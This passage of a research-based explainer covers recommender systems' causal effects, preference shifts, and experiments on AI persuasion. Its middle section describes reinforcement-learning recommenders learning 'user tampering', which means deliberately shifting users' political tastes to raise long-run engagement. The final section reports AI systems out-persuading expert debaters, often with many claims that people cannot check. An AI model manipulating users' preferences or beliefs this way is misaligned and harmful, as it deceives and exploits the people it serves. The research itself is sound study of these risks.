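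The regression explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the new studies, about twice as much as GPT-4.1. In the panel's original survey it explained 15.4%, almost three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. The records therefore contained useful information that the language models did not extract. However, the regression had an advantage because it could learn from other people's answers how, say, a taste for saving money relates to each question, while the language models had to rely on their general training.

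| Predictor in the panel's original survey | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini with the person's record | 5.3% |
| Regression on the same record | 15.4% |
| The person's own earlier answer to the question | about 37% |
| Test-retest ceiling | 61.2% |

The figure for the earlier answer is the square of the correlation between people's first and second answers, 0.61. The 15.4% is a minimum for what the record contains, because a more flexible method might find patterns that a weighted sum misses. Most of the gap between 15.4% and the ceiling could be due to missing information, but these results don't show how much is.

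People's earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, which shows that much of the missing part is predictable in principle. But those answers helped because they were to the same questions. They were deliberately left out of the digital twins' records, since a twin is meant to answer questions the person has never faced.

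## If a system predicted a choice, did it cause it?

About 80% of the hours people watch on Netflix come through its recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes hours spent on titles viewers would have found anyway, so it can't show how much viewing the recommendations caused.

### The incremental effect

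Suppose a music service can either recommend an album to Ana or leave it off her home page. Let Y(1) be 1 if she would play the album when the service recommends it, and 0 if she would not. Let Y(0) be the same for when the service does not recommend it. For people with recorded characteristics x, the incremental effect of the recommendation is:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

E stands for the expected value, or average. Since each outcome is 0 or 1, the effect is the probability of a play with the recommendation minus the probability without it.

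Nobody can observe this difference for one person. The service either recommends the album to Ana tonight or does not, so it observes Y(1) or Y(0) but never both. Trying the other option next week doesn't help, because she may have heard the album or read about it by then. But the service can randomly choose who gets the recommendation and compare the two groups. As Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, this lets researchers estimate the average effect for people who share certain characteristics.

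In the table, Ana already follows the artist and Ben does not.

| | Probability of playing the album if recommended | Probability if not | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A system that maximises predicted plays will recommend the album to Ana, although the recommendation would raise Ben's chance of playing it by ten times as much. If the service recommends it to 100 people like Ana, it will record 90 plays, of which it caused about two. If it recommends it to 100 people like Ben, it will record 30 plays, of which it caused about 20. Counting every play that follows a recommendation as a success makes the recommendations to the first group look three times as effective.

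Even with Ben's figures, we can't tell how many people's choices the recommendation changed. Among 100 people like him, it may have persuaded 20 and put nobody off, or persuaded 30 and put off ten who would otherwise have found the album themselves. An experiment would give the same averages in both cases.

The size of a recommendation's effect also depends on what would be shown in its place. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) define an item's incremental value as what Netflix would lose by replacing it with the recommender's next-best choice. A popular item can therefore have almost no incremental value if its replacement would serve viewers just as well. The researchers estimated this value from logged data for rows of titles on the home page, then compared the estimates with 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows. The estimates explained 82% of the variance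 in the experimental results.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated the incremental effect of Amazon's recommendations without running an experiment. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their data.

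Sharma and colleagues give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Simply counting clicks would attribute that visit to the recommender, but the shopper might well have searched for a hat next anyway. The researchers call this a convenience click, while a causal click takes people to a page they would not otherwise have visited. Convenience clicks are likely on Amazon because the list the researchers studied, which shows what other customers also bought, contains products that the same people tend to want.

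To separate the two kinds of click, they used sudden surges in visits to a product:

1. Amazon's web addresses record how each visitor reached a page. The researchers could therefore tell recommendation clicks from direct visits, such as those from a search.
2. They looked for days on which a product received at least five times its usual number of visits, and found 4,774 surges affecting 4,126 products.
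3. They kept a surge only if direct visits to the recommended products had stayed fairly level. If an author's television appearance makes people want all her books, direct visits to her other books will rise too, and the case is no use.
4. In the cases that remained, the extra visitors showed no sign of wanting the recommended products already, so the researchers treated their clicks as causal. Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visits gave a causal click rate of about 3%.
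5. They applied this rate to the visits in the week before each surge and compared the result with the number of recommendation clicks in that week.

In an invented example, a book's page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on recommendations a day. On the day after a television interview, it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The extra 1,000 visits brought 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, recommendations cause only three of the usual 12 clicks. The other nine (75%) are convenience clicks, which would have happened anyway. The study's overall estimate was similar: at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

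The "at least" holds only if ordinary visitors respond to recommendations as the surge visitors did. People who arrive after an interview may want that one book, while people who are browsing may be more open to a suggestion. The true causal rate for ordinary visitors would then be above 3%. Step 3 could also make the estimate too low, because products with level direct traffic are often ones that few people want, as the researchers acknowledge. Amazon showed the same list to everyone who viewed a page, so the result may not apply to personalised recommendations.

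A follow-up study, *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016), used a method that did not require surges. For each product and recommendation, the researchers tested whether visits to the product's page over 15 days varied independently of direct visits to the recommended product. More than 7,000 of about 114,000 cases passed. The causal click rate in these cases was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% when they counted every click in the full data. They estimated that 50% to 80% of the traffic credited to recommendations, depending on the product category, would have happened without them. The method assumes that whatever makes people want a recommended product also leads at least some of them to visit it directly. Both studies used the same browsing records, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

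Experiments offer a better check. Recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages, and a quarter of that is roughly 8%. Sharma and colleagues note that this is close to the result of a 2012 experiment by Belluf and colleagues, in which recommendations on a Latin American shopping site raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. In *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand* (2018), Kumar and Hosanagar showed recommendations to a random sample of visitors to a US fashion retailer's site and none to a control group. The recommendations raised daily views of a product's page by 7.5% on average.

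Kumar and Hosanagar also found that showing alternatives on a product's page made visitors 1.9% less likely to buy that product but raised sales of the alternatives by 9%. Total sales of a product and its recommended substitutes rose by 11%. A recommender can therefore be valuable even if most clicks on its recommendations would have happened anyway.

### Spotify's test of withholding recommendations

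Spotify regularly withholds recommendations from a small random group to find out what people play without them. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used these data to train a model that predicts how likely each listener is to play a given item with and without a recommendation.

Subtracting a listener's chance of playing an album without a recommendation from their chance of playing it with one would be misleading, because Spotify measures the two over different periods. It counts a play as a response to a recommendation only if it comes within minutes or hours, but counts plays without a recommendation over two days. Suppose a recommendation raises Ana's chance of playing an album within two days from 88% to 90%, but her chance of playing it in the first hour is only 60%. Subtracting 88% from 60% would give −28 points, as if the recommendation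 had made her less likely to play the album.

The researchers used two cut-offs instead. Spotify would recommend an item only if the listener was likely to play it when recommended and unlikely to play it otherwise. This rule can exclude Ana and keep Ben, but it is a rough substitute for the incremental effect. With a 40% cut-off for playing the item anyway, Spotify would withhold it from someone whose chance of playing it would have risen from 50% to 95%, but could recommend it to someone whose chance would rise only from 30% to 35%.

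The test ran for two weeks on millions of users. Compared with the same model without the second cut-off, the new rule had these effects:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown per user | −7.1% | −7.2% to −6.9% |
| Minutes spent on recommended content | −0.37% | −0.86% to +0.21% |

If every recommendation contributed equally to listening, showing 7.1% fewer would have reduced listening by 7.1%. The actual change was small enough to be due to chance, so the withheld recommendations contributed very little. The model was evidently good at finding people like Ana.

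Vlontzos and colleagues go further and infer that about 93% of Spotify's recommendations were already incremental. Their test doesn't support this, because they set the cut-offs in advance to meet targets for reducing the number of recommendations without harming listening. The 7.1% removed therefore partly reflects how many Spotify wanted to remove. A stricter cut-off would have removed more, and listening might have held up just as well.

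This comparison left the other 93% of recommendations in place, so it provides no evidence of their effect. Some must have gone to people who ignored them, and an ignored recommendation doesn't cause a play. Even among people like Ben, only about 20 recommendations in 100 cause one. To estimate the average effect of its recommendations, Spotify could withhold them from some people at random, then compare plays over the same two days between those people and people who received them.

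### Can 75% and 7% both be right?

Sharma and colleagues counted clicks on Amazon, while Vlontzos and colleagues counted recommendations shown on Spotify, which is why their figures seem to conflict. For example, a hypothetical service shows 10,000 recommendations, 700 of them to people like Ana. The other 9,300 go to people who have a 3% chance of playing the item if the service recommends it and a 1% chance otherwise.

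| | Recommendations shown | Plays | Plays that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like Ana | 700 | 630 | 616 |
| Everyone else | 9,300 | 279 | 93 |
| Total | 10,000 | 909 | 709 |

Of the 909 plays, 78% would have happened anyway, which is close to the Amazon estimate. If the service stops recommending the item to people like Ana, it shows 7% fewer recommendations and loses only 14 plays (1.5%), much as Spotify did. The same system can therefore produce figures like both Amazon's and Spotify's. Although the 9,300 remaining recommendations are the more useful ones, only 186 of them cause a play.

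There may also be a real difference between the services. Amazon's shoppers were already looking at a related product and could easily search for another. According to Vlontzos and colleagues, listeners have few other reliable ways to discover what is on Spotify's home page unless they already follow the artist or podcaster closely. If so, a larger share of Spotify plays would depend on the recommendation, though the test did not measure that share.

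### What Netflix's recommendations add

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen if Netflix recommended titles differently. They fitted a model to the viewing of two million US members over five weeks in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available. In the model, each member watches one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal depends on chance and on how well it fits the member's tastes, which the model infers from their viewing history. If Netflix recommends the title, its appeal increases by an amount that depends on the title and its place on the page.

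The researchers then simulated three simpler recommenders and compared engagement, meaning the probability that a member watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles | −12% |
| Basic matrix factorisation, the general approach Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

About 80% of viewing comes through recommendations, but in this model, replacing them with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16%. Most people would still find something to watch. The simulation did not test a home page with no recommendations, so it does not estimate their total effect.

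Zielnicki and colleagues also examined individual titles. A member who gets a Netflix recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average member who does not. The researchers divided this gap into three parts. The invented figures below show how many people in 10,000 would watch a title.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
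| Average members | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Members the system picks | 70 | 126 | 56 |

The gap is 126 − 10 = 116, made up of:

- selection, 70 − 10 = 60, because the members the system picks are more likely to watch the title anyway
- exposure, 8, which is what the recommendation adds for average members
- targeting, 56 − 8 = 48, which is how much more it adds for the members the system picks.

Selection, exposure and targeting make up 52%, 7% and 41% of the gap, close to the published shares of 51.3%, 6.8% and 41.9%. Slightly more than half of the gap would exist without the recommendation, because selection is not an effect of it. The recommendation causes the rest, at least for the recommended title, though some of the viewers it adds would otherwise have watched something else on Netflix.

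The 41.9% targeting share depends on the model's assumption that recommending a title adds the same bonus to its appeal for everyone. When probabilities are low, an equal bonus multiplies each person's chance of watching by about the same factor (1.8 in both rows of the example), which adds far more viewers in a group that was already interested. The share is therefore not evidence that Netflix has found people who are unusually easy to influence, and the model cannot show whether some members with the same tastes are more suggestible than others.

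The model also needs some recommendations to vary for reasons unrelated to taste. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that Netflix's choice of which titles to recommend is effectively random among members and titles that look the same in the data. This is plausible because the system tries out some recommendations to learn from the results. But if the system also used information about tastes that the model lacks, the model would overstate the effect of recommendations by including viewing that would have happened anyway.

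To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million members each. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from outside it. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts and explained 73% of their variance. This is good evidence that the model captures how people switch between titles when recommendations change modestly, but weaker evidence for the 16% figure, because making every recommendation random would be a much bigger change. The researchers point out that members might also come to trust the recommendations less, which would make the loss larger.

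Aridor and colleagues report a direct test of smaller improvements, involving more than 8.5 million members. For 60 days in 2025, one group received every update to the recommendation algorithms while the other kept the old version. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which members watched something by 0.21%. These effects are tiny for any one member, but they are gains in a system that engineers had already been improving for nearly two decades.

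### Who can be moved?

If someone would choose an item anyway with probability p, a recommendation can raise that probability by at most 1 − p. For Ana, the most that any recommendation could add is 12 percentage points. Someone who would almost certainly not choose the item has much more room to move, but may be just as hard to shift. Suppose a message multiplies everyone's odds of acting by 1.65:

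| Chance of acting without the message | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

Persuasion has little effect on people who are nearly certain to choose one way or the other, and the most effect on those in the middle. Athey and colleagues found that this simple rule worked well in an experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

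The researchers then estimated what would have happened if only half of the students had received reminders. Giving priority to those least likely to apply would have worked very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with a moderate chance of applying, and would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for choosing half at random. In this case, predicting what students would do without a reminder helped identify those a reminder could influence.

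Uplift modelling predicts an intervention's effect on different people instead of predicting what they will do. This is harder because researchers never observe the effect itself and have to infer it from noisy comparisons between groups. When Athey and colleagues estimated effects directly with a flexible machine-learning method, reminding the half of people with the largest estimated effects achieved 68% of the benefit, less than the simpler approach based on predicted applications.

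LinkedIn has used uplift modelling to choose which marketing messages to show people in their feeds. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment in which a system that used the predicted effects of messages replaced one that used predicted responses. LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value rose by 7.2% (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%). That interval is wide. The new system also changed how LinkedIn explored new options and allocated messages, so uplift modelling may not account for the whole increase.

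A separate test of the LinkedIn model shows that data useful for predicting a choice may not help predict who can be influenced. When the researchers removed one set of data about members, the model became worse at predicting who would respond. But it was still about as good at ranking members by how much they could be influenced, and some versions were slightly better.

How much a system can change a predictable person's choices depends on why they are predictable. Ana's choice is easy to predict because she would play the album with or without a recommendation, so the system has little influence over it. Someone who nearly always plays whatever is at the top of the screen is just as easy to predict if the system knows what is there, but changing the top item would usually change what they play. A record of correct predictions doesn't distinguish between people like these, so a service has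 to vary what it shows and see whose choices change.

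## Do recommender systems change what people want and believe?

If Netflix recommends a thriller and Ana watches it instead of a comedy, the recommendation has changed her choice, but she may not like thrillers more than she did before. A recommendation could also change how much she says she liked the film. Over months or years, many recommendations could change her tastes or opinions. Evidence of one of these changes is not evidence of the others. The experiments at Netflix and elsewhere show that recommendations change some choices, and laboratory experiments show that predicted ratings change what people say they like. The evidence on lasting tastes and opinions comes from simulations and field experiments with conflicting results.

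### False predictions and people's own ratings

Some services show people a prediction of how they will rate an item. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether seeing the prediction affects the rating people give. In the first of their three experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a comedy they had not seen before. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five, but both numbers were invented. The table shows the average ratings people gave after watching.

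| When people saw the prediction | Told 1.5 stars | Told 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no predicted rating gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars. Those who saw a high prediction before watching rated it 0.70 stars above those who saw a low one. The effect was about as strong when the prediction appeared only after the episode, so the prediction probably changed how people chose a rating rather than how much they enjoyed watching. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the difference shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant, so people were evidently not just copying any number they saw.

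The second experiment used a real recommender system to predict how each of 197 people would rate a show they had not seen. The researchers showed each person the true prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Relative to the true predictions, ratings were about half a star higher from people shown a raised prediction than from those shown a lowered one. Seeing the true prediction rather than none made no difference to ratings.

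In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. For each star of shift, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on average. People differed a lot in how closely they followed the shifted predictions. The correlation between the shift and the person's rating, measured relative to the true prediction, ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, with an average of 0.37.

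These results suggest that people don't have a fixed rating in mind for a system to predict. But people moved their ratings only about a third of the way towards the false number, so most of the rating still came from other things, including their reaction to the joke. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did something similar when they priced bets.

This pull towards a number, which psychologists call anchoring, also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ana would have given a film three stars, but the service predicts four and shows her that prediction. If she responds like the average participant, she will give it 3.35 stars, and the error will appear to be 0.65 stars instead of one. Her rating then becomes data for the next prediction. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that such ratings reduce the quality of later recommendations. If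 Ana rated the film again after seeing the same prediction, it could influence her again, and the effect could look like a stable part of her taste.

Displayed recommendations change how much people are willing to pay as well as how they rate things, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of later research. But the 2013 experiments collected ratings right after people had watched or read something, so they can't show whether a false prediction changes what people like a month later.

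### How a system could gain by changing people

A recommender that maximises the chance of a click on the next item gains nothing from changing Ana's tastes for next month. Some services instead use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward in total. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that this creates an incentive to change users when the reward is long-run engagement:

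1. What people see can change what they like.
2. Some preferences produce more engagement than others, because more content suits them or because people who hold them choose more consistently.
3. A sequence of recommendations that moves people towards those preferences therefore earns more reward in the long run.
4. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so the system can come to use such a sequence even though nobody designed it to change anyone.

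In an invented example, a news app shows Ana one article today and one tomorrow. She has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. But if she sees a right-wing article today, it annoys her so much that her chance of clicking on a left-wing one tomorrow rises to 75%.

| Plan | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
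| Left-wing, then left-wing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right-wing, then left-wing | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A system that maximises today's clicks will start with the left-wing article, while one that maximises total clicks will start with the article Ana is likely to ignore. If the change in Ana lasted for a month, the gain would be much larger, about 22 clicks over 30 days instead of 12. Ana has also become easier to predict. The best guess about whether she will click on a left-wing article used to be right 60% of the time and is now right 75%.

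Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this strategy user tampering. By their definition, a system uses it if, in at least one situation, it has learned to make a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

The researchers trained a reinforcement learning system on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers programmed partisan users to prefer their own side more strongly after seeing articles from the other side. With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what they clicked on, showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched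 to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It used no such strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could drift. Some tastes made a user's choices less random, and so more rewarding for the recommender. The table gives two scores for the items users chose, one based on their tastes at the time and one based on their initial tastes.

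| What the recommender maximised | Engagement, by current tastes | Value of the same items, by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Maximising long-run engagement raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's tastes, though less, so a system can change its users' tastes without planning ahead. The penalty largely prevented the shift, and engagement was only 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender.

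People's tastes also change without a recommender, so a service that kept them fixed would be doing something odd too. The penalty therefore used a second comparison, with how tastes would change if users saw random items, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

All of these users were simulated. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect into their users, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive. The simulations show that a learning algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but not that real people's preferences change in the way the strategy requires. The benefit of tampering was small even in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where a simple rule earned a similar reward by making random recommendations for the first ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful source. The algorithm still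 learned to tamper each time they retrained it.

The simulated users also did nothing to protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a mathematical model of people who deliberately ignore some recommendations. Each opinion is a number between −1 and 1. When someone clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the current opinions of the people around them and the position of the recommended item. When they don't click, the item is left out of the average. A "reactive" user becomes less likely to click each time their opinion has moved too far from their original one.

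Suppose a user with no social contacts forms each new opinion as an average weighted 50% on their original opinion, 30% on their current one and 20% on the recommended item. If the user starts at 0 and the system always recommends items at 1, clicking every time moves the opinion to about 0.29, where it stays. Clicking at random half the time moves it to 0.15 on average. A reactive user who tolerates a drift of up to 0.2 eventually stops clicking and returns to 0.

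This protection requires the user to give up all the content, so the reactive strategy is better only for someone who cares enough about keeping their original opinion. The protection is also incomplete for people whose friends keep clicking, because those friends will pass on some of the influence. The model assumes that people can tell how far their opinions have drifted, which may be difficult if the change is slow.

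### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments on social media can test the first step of the argument, that recommendations change people. In the largest, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, they replaced the algorithmic feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

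The change led people to spend much less time on the platforms and to see more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises two related experiments. One showed people less content from like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes.

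In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using a site they had built to resemble YouTube. The site showed real videos on political issues, and the researchers made its recommendations either balanced or slanted towards one side. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy. But the sessions were short, so the result is weak evidence of what years of slanted recommendations would do.

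Two experiments on X found political effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to detect posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by about the same amount. Seeing more also immediately increased anger and sadness.

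Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied the feed as X had designed it. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

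| Outcome among people who started with the chronological feed | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the two parties. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on any of these measures.

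A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. If answers follow a bell curve and we randomly pick one person who switched to the algorithmic feed and one who did not, the person who switched would be more conservative about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. Such a shift could matter in a close election but is far too small to determine what a particular person believes.

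X's algorithm favoured posts that attract a lot of engagement, and it showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did. The experiment provides no evidence of user tampering, which would mean that the algorithm had learned to make people more conservative so that they would be easier to satisfy later.

### Why the results differ

Experiment length can't be the main reason the results differ, since three months on Facebook had no detectable effect on attitudes and ten days on X did. What the researchers changed probably matters more. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, people saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. On X, Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect.

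The effect of switching feeds may also depend on which feed people start with. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence could remain. This would explain why turning it off had so little effect on X, and perhaps on Facebook and Instagram.

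The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nobody was randomly assigned to have the algorithmic feed turned on for several weeks and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated on average than the rest, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

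Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. People may have held few firm views about the investigations into Trump or the war in Ukraine, while many had supported the same party for decades. X's algorithm seemed to affect mainly Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to conservative posts, although the sample was too small to be sure.

If switching an algorithm off can't undo its effects, experiments that only switch it off will underestimate its total influence. But they don't show by how much, and the results from X are specific to that platform in 2023. A better test would randomly assign new users to different feeds on the day they join and follow them from then on.

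### Which preference does a click reveal?

Even if a recommender system never changes what people want, it may predict what they do on impulse rather than what they would choose on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a person as having two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. Impulse can keep someone scrolling when, on reflection, they would rather stop. A longer session may therefore mean that the content is better or just that it is harder to stop scrolling through, and engagement data alone can't always show which.

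Suppose that when Ana's feed shows cooking videos, she watches three and is glad she did. When it shows people arguing, she watches twelve and wishes she had stopped after two. A system that maximises viewing will show her the arguments. More data on what she watches would improve the system's predictions, but it would not stop the system from showing her videos she regrets watching, because it already predicts correctly that she will keep watching.

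*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2023) compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with the newest posts from accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. When asked which posts they wanted to see, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but did not prefer its political ones. Engagement was therefore a worse guide to what people wanted to see in politics than it was overall.

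The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues weakly supports the same conclusion. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on raised people's engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on their wellbeing. This is weaker evidence than asking people about particular posts, because a feed could give them what they want without making them happier with their lives.

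Considered answers also have problems. Someone may say they want documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them, then enjoy a comedy more and not regret it. The anchoring experiments show that what people say they like depends partly on what a system has just told them. A service could reduce these problems by asking people later whether they were glad they had watched something, without showing them a prediction first.

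What people click on and what they are later glad to have seen are best predicted separately. Recommender systems learn mostly from records of the first, such as clicks, plays and viewing time. A system may therefore predict very accurately that someone will open a post but have little information about whether they would have asked to see it.

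## How far do persuasive AI systems move people, and does knowing the person help?

A recommender system influences people mainly through what it shows them. A persuasion system can also give them reasons, answer their objections and ask them to act. In most experiments on such systems, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI system that tries to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, after adjusting for their initial ratings.

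### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. The first three experiments covered ten policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

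| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online survey panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI average.

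The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average effect rose by one point, which could be chance. The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length made much more difference than the coaching, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

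The AI's advantage therefore came from how much it could say, not from a better sense of what would work on a particular person. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in average effects, while the average number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

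Older evidence is less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and some of the studies used models as old as GPT-3. Seven of the 12 comparisons also involved a single written message, so AI couldn't benefit from its writing speed as it could in a conversation.

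Winning a debate also doesn't necessarily mean changing anyone's mind. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), independent raters judged that a language model argued better than its human expert opponents in 51.2% of their formal debates. The model ranked sixth of 21 debaters by average score, and its main advantages were in presentation, such as clarity and confidence.

### Signatures and donations

People can move 13 points on an opinion scale without acting on their new view. So Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The two experiments, run with the UK AI Security Institute, involved 14,779 people. A conversation with an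 AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined several techniques. Across versions of the AI, effects on support were only weakly correlated with effects on signing (0.05 and 0.18 in the two experiments). These correlations come from just 15 and eight versions, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

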